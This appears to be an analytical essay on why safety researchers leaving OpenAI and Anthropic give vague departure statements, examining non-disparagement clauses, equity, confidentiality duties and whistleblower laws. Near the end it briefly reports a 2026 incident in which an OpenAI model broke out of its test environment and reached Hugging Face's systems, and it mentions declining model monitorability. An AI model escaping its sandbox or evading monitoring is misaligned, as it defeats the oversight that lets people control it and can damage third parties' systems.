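By their own accounts, neither Barnes nor Hilton withheld a particular criticism because of the threat of a penalty. Hilton signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (also quoted in Fortune, 2024), but according to The Decoder he had left on good terms and hadn't intended to criticise OpenAI. Barnes said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought signing had probably influenced her anyway, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that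 AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Someone with that attitude might keep a promise that no court would enforce. But she considered confidentiality agreements and informal pressure from companies bigger restraints.

Hilton also suggested that some people never noticed the clause when they signed. These accounts make the agreement look less powerful than its wording implies, but they come from two people who were willing to discuss it. Former employees who held back a serious criticism may be less willing.

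### Why so few announced their release

The *Canaries* post listed some 500 people who might have signed a promise not to criticise OpenAI. At the time, only five had publicly reported that the company had released them. The post said that many others were probably still unable to speak, and it asked former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices in which an internet company declares that it has never received a secret government order for its users' data. If the company receives one, it takes down the notice, and its users can guess why. In the OpenAI version, each person who announces that they are free makes the silence of the others more noticeable.

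Silence is evidence of a non-disparagement agreement only if people who are free to criticise the company usually say so, and most of them didn't. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the release later told her they had received it, and she saw no reason why OpenAI would have singled them out. Many others told her the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she had heard from no one who had signed after 2019 and was still waiting. People who signed earlier didn't reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

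Hilton, who had received the release himself, gave four reasons why so few people had mentioned it:

- There was still some legal ambiguity, and OpenAI had other ways to retaliate.
- Some people were taking their time over what to say.
- Most people didn't want to associate themselves publicly with a controversy.
- Most weren't inclined to criticise their former employer anyway, so their own release didn't seem very important to them.

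Only the first reason has much to do with the agreement. Piper's interviews are better evidence than a count of public announcements, because she asked people who had no other reason to come forward. The figure of five is therefore a poor estimate of how many people OpenAI had released.

Piper's finding also weakens the idea that the promise was holding back many accusations. If she was right, hundreds of people became free to criticise OpenAI again in May 2024, but only a few did so publicly in the following weeks. Some may have needed more time, and all of them still had to keep internal information secret.

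The authors worried most about former employees who were testing AI models or advising governments. Their examples included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of its British counterpart, though they didn't know whether either had signed. Hilton pointed out that people in such jobs need to appear neutral, which already gives them a reason not to attack a particular company. This makes their silence even harder to interpret and gives them good reason to disclose any promise they have made, since nobody could detect its influence from what they say.

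### Anthropic's concealed clauses

Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that this was the company's official position.

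McCandlish also regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka asked whether this was a lie, as he was confident that at least one employee's agreement had very clearly forbidden any mention of the clause. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, said that his own agreement had also been explicit about this, though he allowed that McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic meant everyone could now talk about their non-disparagement agreements, and wasn't denying that it had ever offered confidential ones. Habryka replied that this didn't answer his question.

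Habryka had the stronger argument. An agreement that expressly forbids someone to mention it isn't unclear, and McCandlish nearly conceded this in the second comment, without admitting that such agreements existed.

Nanda also warned that an exception for safety might leave the promise in force on every other subject. It isn't always obvious what counts as safety. A former employee who accused Anthropic's leaders of being dishonest with staff might consider this a safety concern, while the leaders might not. Anthropic soon released Nanda from the whole promise, but he noted that its position on other employees remained unclear. McCandlish said the company would continue to honour its mutual agreements.

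Anthropic's clauses put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's. Someone who turned down severance lost perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay, but kept every share they had already earned. The clauses probably also affected fewer people, because they came mainly with severance. But the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way at both companies. Until that summer, outsiders could not know which former Anthropic employees had promised not to criticise the company.

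Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published its full exit papers since 2024, so it is not certain what people sign in 2026. On the public record, OpenAI has dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic has been removing it from its standard agreements. This fits what happened in 2026, when Hitzig, Coxon and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired all publicly criticised their former employers. Neither company is known to have accused any of them of breaking a promise not to disparage it.

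### Critics who spoke anyway

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the release. He expected to lose his vested units for refusing, and estimated that they made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't agreed to keep the terms secret, he could tell Piper about them, which is largely how the public learned of the agreement.

Kokotajlo had accepted a very large loss to be free to criticise OpenAI, so his first public remarks are a good test of what the promise was suppressing. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his forum profile, where he wrote that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* records that he also told Vox he had joined "with substantial hope". Both remarks were vague and didn't identify an event, a decision or a person. His complaint in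 June about GPT-4 in Bing was more specific, but it was aimed at Microsoft.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, is a similar case. The *Canaries* post lists her among the people whom the agreement didn't bind because they hadn't signed it or hadn't received it. The Decoder reported that she wanted fundamental improvements in areas including decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement. The list of topics is detailed, but it doesn't identify any decision that went wrong.

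The two people without a promise not to criticise the company were not noticeably more specific than those with one. This suggests that such promises are not the main cause of vagueness, although two people is a small sample and both still had a duty of confidentiality.

Leike's case is less clear because he doesn't seem to have said whether he signed. He posted his thread on 17 May, three days after he resigned and before OpenAI released anyone, so he would still have been within even the shorter, seven-day deadline. He may not have signed yet, may have refused, or may have signed and decided to break the promise. In each case he had reason to think his units were at risk, and he criticised the company anyway. Fortune treated the clause as a key reason why few people besides Leike had spoken up. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Leike didn't say how much computing power his team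 had asked for.

The main weakness in this explanation is that a non-disparagement clause covers vague criticism as well as specific criticism. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" would have broken the promise just as clearly as a dated account of a skipped test. A person who feared the clause would therefore have reason to say nothing, or only pleasant things, but much less reason to criticise the company bluntly and leave out the details. Specific criticism might do more damage, and so expose its author to a larger claim, but this is only a difference of degree. A neutral description of a test result might even be safer under the clause than a general attack, although it would be more likely to breach confidentiality.

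The statements also didn't become much more specific after OpenAI dropped the promise. The open letter of June 2024 appeared about two weeks after OpenAI announced that it was releasing former employees from the promise, and Platformer still found that the signatories offered few details. They blamed confidentiality agreements. Brundage, Ngo and Campbell all left later that year, when OpenAI's standard exit papers should no longer have included the promise, and Ngo and Campbell wrote two of the vaguer farewells.

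Sharma resigned from Anthropic, so he probably received no severance agreement. If he had promised not to criticise the company, its 2024 policy would have allowed him to disclose the promise. The only restriction he mentioned in his letter was confidentiality.

A non-disparagement clause could still explain a habit of hinting. An open accusation would be easy to quote in court, but a company would struggle to prove that someone had broken the promise by advising colleagues to "say true things", so someone under OpenAI's old agreement might well have hinted at criticisms instead of stating them. Campbell and Ngo both did something like this, but about six months after OpenAI said it had stopped asking people to make the promise.

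## Shares and the money at stake

Former employees who never promised to stay quiet may still have a lot of money in the company they want to criticise. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the options and share awards it had granted were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages about $43.9 million per employee, though individual holdings can't be worked out from the average. Few people would risk that much to add detail to a farewell post, though a statement puts the money at risk only in some circumstances, which depend on the kind of shares the person has.

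### Four kinds of holding

| Holding | What public criticism could cost someone who has left | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | Normally nothing, because the person lost them by leaving | Coxon's Anthropic shares |
| Vested shares that the company can cancel | The whole holding | OpenAI units under the exit terms it dropped in May 2024 |
| Vested shares that the holder can sell only when the company allows | Possibly the chance to turn them into money | OpenAI units at the sales it organised |
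| Freely tradable shares | Any fall in the share price that the criticism causes | Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which DeepMind staff receive |

One person can have several kinds of holding at once, as Coxon did before he resigned. A holding also changes as shares vest and when a private company lists on a stock exchange.

### Unvested shares

Some people argue that safety researchers are vague because they hold large grants of unvested shares, which they could lose by making a detailed accusation but probably wouldn't lose by making a vague one.

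Many researchers have large unvested grants. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, relayed reports that Anthropic staff were "sitting on" $232.5 billion. But more than a third of that, about $85 billion at the offer price of $83, was in restricted stock units, which become shares only if the holder keeps working there long enough. There were about 1.03 billion of these units, and EconoTimes notes that none had met its service condition by 19 November.

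The argument fails at the next step, because people who leave normally lose their unvested shares whatever they say. Coxon told Axios that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he would have lost them whether his farewell was warm or angry.

The argument is stronger for people who stay. A researcher who publicly accuses an employer may lose the job and any unvested shares, which could keep the researcher from complaining publicly until after resigning. But this risk doesn't always keep employees quiet. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's post about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, when both still worked there and presumably had unvested shares.

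Unvested shares explain when people leave better than they explain why their statements are vague. Someone who loses faith in a company in March may wait until more shares vest in June, and by then the statement may describe a general mood instead of the meeting that caused it. Nobody in these cases has described doing this. Axios observed that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably with vested stock. Coxon could have made money by waiting two more months, so his early exit is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he knew of a particular incident.

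Some leavers do still have unvested shares to lose:

- A severance agreement can let shares keep vesting for a while after the last day of work, or vest all at once. The company can ask for a promise of silence in return.
- Under some share plans, people who stay on as paid advisers continue to vest.
- Employees who post a farewell during their notice period are still employees, and the company might end their employment before the next vesting date.

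None of the researchers discussed here has mentioned having such a deal. The three whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 are the most likely to have been offered severance, but they criticised the company publicly anyway.

### A small chance of a large loss

Departing employees have much more reason to be careful about what they say if the company can cancel their vested shares. According to Altman, OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel vested units, but even an unlikely threat can matter to someone with a large holding.

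Ana and Ben have both left the same company, and each has $500,000 in savings. Ana also has $5 million in vested units that the company could cancel, while Ben has none. Both believe there is a 2 percent chance that the company will cancel any units they hold if they publish a detailed accusation. Ana's expected loss is therefore 2 percent of $5 million, or $100,000, and Ben's is zero.

The expected loss understates Ana's problem, because she would lose most of what she owns. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, the most Ana would pay to remove the risk, in millions of dollars, is

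5.5 × (1 − (0.5 / 5.5)^0.02) ≈ 0.258

or about $258,000. The fraction is the share of her wealth that she would keep if the company cancelled her units, and 0.02 is the chance that it does.

Ana could also make a vague accusation. If it carried half the risk of a detailed one, the same formula gives a cost of about $130,000. Leaving out the details would save her $128,000, but saying nothing would save her all $258,000. If a vague accusation carried only a 0.1 percent risk, it would cost her about $13,000 and would start to look like a good compromise.

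Fear of losing shares leads people to criticize vaguely only if they think vague criticism is far safer than detailed criticism. OpenAI's old terms gave them little reason to think so, since the promise not to disparage the company covered both. Silence was the obvious choice for someone in Ana's position. Ben had no financial reason to be silent or vague.

### Barnes's attempts to sell

A company that decides when people can sell their shares has some power over them even if it never cancels any. Barnes wrote in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold earlier, but she only occasionally had the chance.

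Barnes had also looked for other ways to get rid of the units, but OpenAI didn't let her donate them, put them in a donor-advised fund (an account from which a person later gives to charities) or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of whatever her OpenAI equity turned out to be worth.

OpenAI's rules therefore left Barnes with a financial interest that she was trying to end. Under the pledge, she would personally keep only a fifth of any gain from a rise in OpenAI's value, but someone who plans to give shares away may still want them to be worth a lot so that the charity gets more.

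Her account gives little support to the idea that OpenAI's control over share sales kept people quiet. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity or stop her from selling it, so that power could hardly have influenced what she said. It may have worried others more after May 2024, when the threats became public.

Hilton pointed out in a reply to the post that several jobs in AI policy and safety testing require people to sell or donate their shares in AI companies. If people in those jobs still say little about a former employer, shares in that company are unlikely to be the reason.

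The same comments include an argument about whether AI researchers should care about money. One reader thought wealth would be useless after superhuman AI arrived, because people would either be dead or have everything they needed. Others replied that people care about their families in the meantime, that money can pay for safety work now, and that wealth might keep its value. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's release shows that some researchers will give up a fortune, though most might not.

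### A stake in the company's value

Former employees who still own shares have a financial interest in the company's success, even if the company never threatens them, because their shares become more valuable as the company does.

Coxon raised this himself, telling Axios that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering a common suspicion that warnings about dangerous AI are advertising, because investors may conclude that a model capable of killing everyone must also be very good at business. He had already denied in his resignation post that AI developers' fears were a marketing stunt.

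This suspicion suggests that shares could give researchers a reason to raise a vague alarm rather than stay silent. A shareholder might raise the value of their holding by warning that AI in general is frighteningly powerful, but would probably lower it by revealing that the company had skipped a particular test. The theory fits Coxon badly, though. He had no Anthropic shares, and his warning was still general. His OpenAI equity gave him some interest in the industry's value, and perhaps in trouble for a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI too. Axios did not report how much his OpenAI equity was worth.

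Hitzig also fits the theory poorly. She presumably had vested equity after two years at OpenAI, yet she attacked the advertising that the company was counting on for revenue.

The sums involved are also small for any one person. A hypothetical holding of 50,000 Anthropic shares was worth about $4.4 million at the closing price of $88.30 on 20 November 2026. If a departure statement pushed the price down by 1 percent, the company would lose almost $12 billion in value, but the holder would lose about $44,000. The shares had opened the previous day at $111.50, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so the holding had lost about $1.2 million in two days of ordinary trading. Nobody with that many shares would have much financial reason to worry about the wording of a post.

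A financial stake may affect what people believe more than what they choose to say. Someone with most of their wealth in a company has a reason to hope that its leaders are responsible, and may be slower to conclude that they aren't. They could then hedge out of sincere doubt, without any calculation about money. This influence would be very hard to detect, even for the person concerned.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

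Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that its ordinary shares had no public market before its listing. Sharma and Coxon both left before then. Sharma had been there for two years, well past the six-month minimum, so he probably had vested shares that he couldn't sell on a stock exchange. Among the people who left Anthropic, he is the most likely to have been cautious because of his shares. But he didn't mention shares in his letter, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it had never tied a promise of silence to vested equity.

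Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Employees could not sell everything at once. Companies going public normally have existing holders sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic's lock-up lets directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, sell up to 10 percent of the group's total locked-up holdings from the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which draws on the amended filing of 10 November.

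MarketWatch took the later dates from the final prospectus, the document that sets out the terms for investors. The totals include shares held by outside investors as well as staff.

| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million (staff, former staff, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers) |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
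| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| After later results, over the following year | The rest, in stages |

In early December 2026, former Anthropic employees with vested shares can sell some of them but must wait to sell the rest. They are still better off than former OpenAI employees were in early 2024, because the dates when they can sell are public and Anthropic can't easily punish a critic by excluding them from a sale. Once the lock-up ends, they can sell or donate their shares without waiting for Anthropic to organise it, so someone in Barnes's position could quickly end the conflict of interest.

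Employees other than the co-founders also get Class E shares, a new type that lets them vote on a few matters. These shares carry no right to the company's profits or value, so they add nothing to the money at stake.

The listing may also give former employees a new reason to be careful about what they say. American securities law generally forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. A former employee who sold shares and revealed an undisclosed safety failure the next day could face questions about the sale, even if the revelation was true. Expressing general concern would be less likely to cause that problem. The safest course would be to sell well before learning anything alarming, which is hard to plan, or to publish first and sell later, possibly at a lower price.

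DeepMind is a possible comparison, because its staff have long received shares in a listed company. If companies' control over share sales were a major cause of vagueness, people leaving DeepMind should be noticeably more specific than those who left OpenAI or Anthropic while their shares were hard to sell. These cases include too few detailed statements from DeepMind leavers to check this. Anthropic's leavers will provide a better test from late 2027, when most of them should be able to sell freely.

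## Duties to keep internal information secret

A former employee who has sold every share and never promised not to criticise the company still has to keep its internal information secret. This confidentiality duty restricts different remarks from a non-disparagement clause, as these invented examples show:

| Basis of the remark | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Neither applies: "Its published safety policy is the best in the industry" | Non-disparagement: "Its published safety policy is reckless" |
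| Internal information | Confidentiality: "The unreleased model passed every safety test" | Both: "The unreleased model failed a safety test in March" |

When OpenAI and Anthropic began removing their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, most former employees became free to criticise anything already public. They still couldn't reveal internal information, and most of the detail missing from departure statements would have to come from it.

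### Strong opinions without internal facts

Barnes, the head of METR, thought confidentiality restrained former employees more than OpenAI's exit agreement did. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she argued that confidentiality agreements already prohibit any criticism based on something a person observed inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information.

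A confidentiality duty protects information, and people can publish a conclusion without revealing the information behind it. A researcher who writes "I no longer trust the leadership" may be drawing on two years of meetings, but a competitor would learn nothing about those meetings from the statement. A strict lawyer might still object, though no company seems to have done so in these cases.

If confidentiality were the only restraint, departing researchers would express strong opinions and describe public events precisely, but reveal almost no internal facts. Several of them did this. Hitzig was precise about OpenAI's advertising, which was public, but vague about what she had seen at work. Krueger, who had made no promise not to criticise OpenAI, listed areas where it needed to improve but named no decision that had gone wrong. Coxon expressed a very strong opinion without revealing anything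 internal when he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Leike is a partial exception, because he disclosed internal information when he said his team was "struggling" for computing power. But he gave no figures, and figures would have been much more useful to competitors. Confidentiality could explain why he left them out, though he hasn't said so.

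Confidentiality doesn't explain mild opinions well. Ngo and Campbell could have written that OpenAI's leaders were making bad decisions without revealing what those decisions were. Ngo instead hoped for more "clarity", and Campbell gave her colleagues advice. Either they didn't hold harsher opinions, or they softened them for some reason other than secrecy.

### Sharma's footnote

Mrinank Sharma is the clearest case, because he said that confidentiality was stopping him from sharing more. In a footnote to his remark about "pressures to set aside what matters most", he wrote that he had discussed the subject in greater detail in two documents. One is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the other is *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He wrote that he would like to share them but was "bound by internal confidentiality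 agreements".

The footnote is good evidence that Sharma had more to say about the pressures than he put in the letter. It also shows that he wanted people to read it. Departing researchers rarely say what they are leaving out, so outsiders usually have to guess whether there is more.

The footnote is much weaker evidence that the documents describe an incident, because both titles sound like proposals. A proposal for more internal accountability might open with a list of things that had gone wrong, or with a general argument that a company under commercial pressure needs better checks. Sharma's phrase "in greater detail" fits either.

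Confidentiality doesn't fully explain why Sharma's letter is vague about "pressures". He said he couldn't share the documents, and quoting or closely paraphrasing them would probably have breached the same agreements. But he could have said, without revealing anything sensitive, whether the pressures came mainly from competitors, investors or managers. AI executives often complain about competition in public.

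The titles identify two documents, so they count as a specific claim even though outsiders can't read the contents. A regulator with the power to demand records, or a lawyer in a lawsuit, could ask for the documents by name. A journalist could ask Anthropic to publish them, with sensitive passages removed if necessary. Anthropic can waive its own confidentiality agreements, so if it refused, readers would at least know that the decision was the company's.

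### What whistleblower law allows

Whistleblower laws let people break confidentiality in some circumstances, depending on who they are, what they know and whom they tell.

California's SB 53 is the most relevant, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and the legislature wrote it for frontier AI companies. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026, a few weeks before Sharma left Anthropic. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the main whistleblower section, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* has the definitions. A researcher who wants to use it has to go through three steps:

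1. The researcher must be a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One example of such an incident is a loss of control over a model that injures someone.
2. The researcher must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's own rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also has to involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.
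3. The researcher must tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

If a report passes all three steps, the company can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it. If the company punishes the researcher and the case goes to court, the researcher has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

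Suppose a biosecurity researcher finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and her manager wants to release it anyway. She can take the test results to the Attorney General, but she can't post them on X. The legal research organisation LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

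SB 53 may not help a researcher after she resigns, either. Its definition of who is covered refers to "an employee responsible for" such risks and doesn't mention former employees. A court might decide that it covers someone who learned of the danger while working there, but she would be safer reporting before she leaves.

LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered, though the boundary is unclear. Contractors are not covered, even though AI companies often hire them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who was eligible. The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but an employee can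 also sue for damages.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 made this protection more useful by making it illegal for large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who knows that a company's public account of its safety work is false can therefore report this to the authorities, but still can't correct the account in public.

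Other laws differ in what people can report, but only one of them sometimes covers a former employee's public post:

| Law | Status | What people can report | To whom | Former employee posting publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company | No |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | In force | Violations of law | Government agencies, some people inside the company | No |
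| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Still a bill in August 2026 | Substantial and specific dangers, violations of law | Authorities or people inside the company | No |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | In force | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Sometimes |
| Rule 21F-17 (US securities) | In force | Possible securities violations | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
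| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | In force | Suspected violations of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | No |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. That phrase has long been used in the law for federal employees, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe, so the bill would cover many risks too small for SB 53. The amendment would also protect contractors. But Congress showed little sign of hurrying in September. Lau and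 colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Of these laws, only the EU directive can protect public posts, and it covers former employees. They can go public if they have already told the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It would probably not protect someone who worked in San Francisco, as most of the researchers in these cases did.

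SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using a confidentiality agreement to stop anyone, including a former employee, from talking to the SEC about a possible securities violation. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that the company's agreements broke this rule, the Washington Post reported. Anthropic's stock-market listing may make securities law more useful to its staff, because the company now has to describe its risks accurately to public investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation, but in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the act does not protect people who leak to the press.

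The trade-secrets act similarly makes a researcher immune from a trade-secret claim for describing a secret training method to a government official, in confidence and solely to report a suspected crime. This immunity does not cover describing the method in a blog post.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about these gaps in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, quotes their view that the companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

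They asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that people should normally try this first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also wanted the companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after this process had failed. None of the American laws above protects people from retaliation for going public in this way.

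SB 53 has partly addressed their complaint about lawful risks, but it probably wouldn't cover most of what departing researchers have complained about. Leike complained that his team struggled for computing power. A company can lawfully give its safety researchers too few chips, and it would be hard to show that the shortage posed a specific danger of 50 deaths. Sharma's "pressures" are even further from the legal definition, unless his two documents describe something much more serious than their titles suggest.

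In a more dangerous case, in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Under SB 53, much would depend on whether the employee could reasonably have expected over a billion dollars of damage.

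The law mainly protects private reports to officials, so a researcher who follows it carefully might give the Attorney General names and dates but give the public only a general warning. Someone who leaves with a vague statement may therefore also have made a detailed report that nobody outside the government has seen. There is no public sign that Sharma, Leike or Campbell made such a report, but a private report might not leave one. Details can also reach reporters without appearing in anyone's departure statement. Lau and colleagues note a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. That account is more specific than most of the statements people have signed.

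### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Two days later, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe a different situation for each person:

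- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation and that he made every effort to follow them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
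- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

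They also denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article about OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It said it encourages debate about safety and doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but didn't say what any of them had shared, or with whom. It also didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

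Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The researchers' account is more detailed, but OpenAI thinks it leaves something out. OpenAI may have good reasons to say little, such as protecting the three people's privacy or avoiding a lawsuit. But its statement is vague in the same way as many departure statements, because it suggests a serious problem without giving outsiders anything to check.

The three cases may also have different explanations. According to ABC News, Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests". This fits his own account and Korbak's better than Wang's, since reading an executive's email has no obvious connection with safety. It would fit Wang's too if the email was a pretext, and she did describe the dismissals as a "maneuver". Sayidali and colleagues mention another disputed firing, in January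 2026, when a safety executive at OpenAI lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove that such a firing is retaliation.

Korbak and colleagues said the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", meaning that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They gave no example of someone who had kept quiet, and people who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral judges of the effect. But their claim is plausible, because staff who don't know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired are safest having fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules, as the letter asked, even if all three firings were justified.

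A rough test of the claim is whether OpenAI staff keep signing public statements. According to the letter, 394 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition about slowing AI development, before the dismissals. If a similar petition drew far fewer OpenAI signatures, that would support the claim, though staff might also refuse to sign because they disagreed with the petition.

The October dismissals can't explain why Sharma was vague in February, or why Ngo and Campbell were vague in 2024. An earlier firing might have influenced Ngo and Campbell. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive details. His account resembles Balesni's. People who left OpenAI later that year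 would have known it was willing to enforce its secrecy rules against safety staff, but none seems to have mentioned him as a reason for saying less.

Barnes had already pointed out that AI companies can enforce such rules unevenly, listing among their informal powers being "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies" with someone they were unhappy with. Safety researchers talk to outside experts as part of their work, so a company that looks can probably find a questionable disclosure by most of them. Even careful researchers therefore have some reason to worry about annoying the company.

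The letter also follows the pattern Barnes's argument would predict. The three gave a lot of detail about the dismissals, which they needed to defend themselves, but much less about the danger. They mentioned a drop in the monitorability of "Astra-class models" but gave no measurements, and they supported their warning by quoting public remarks by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

### Details that researchers choose to withhold

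Some researchers would keep certain details secret even if no contract required it. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. If he knew of a way around them, publishing it could help a terrorist, so he would have had a strong moral reason to keep it secret. A description of a new training method could also help a competitor build more capable models sooner, which many safety researchers are trying to prevent.

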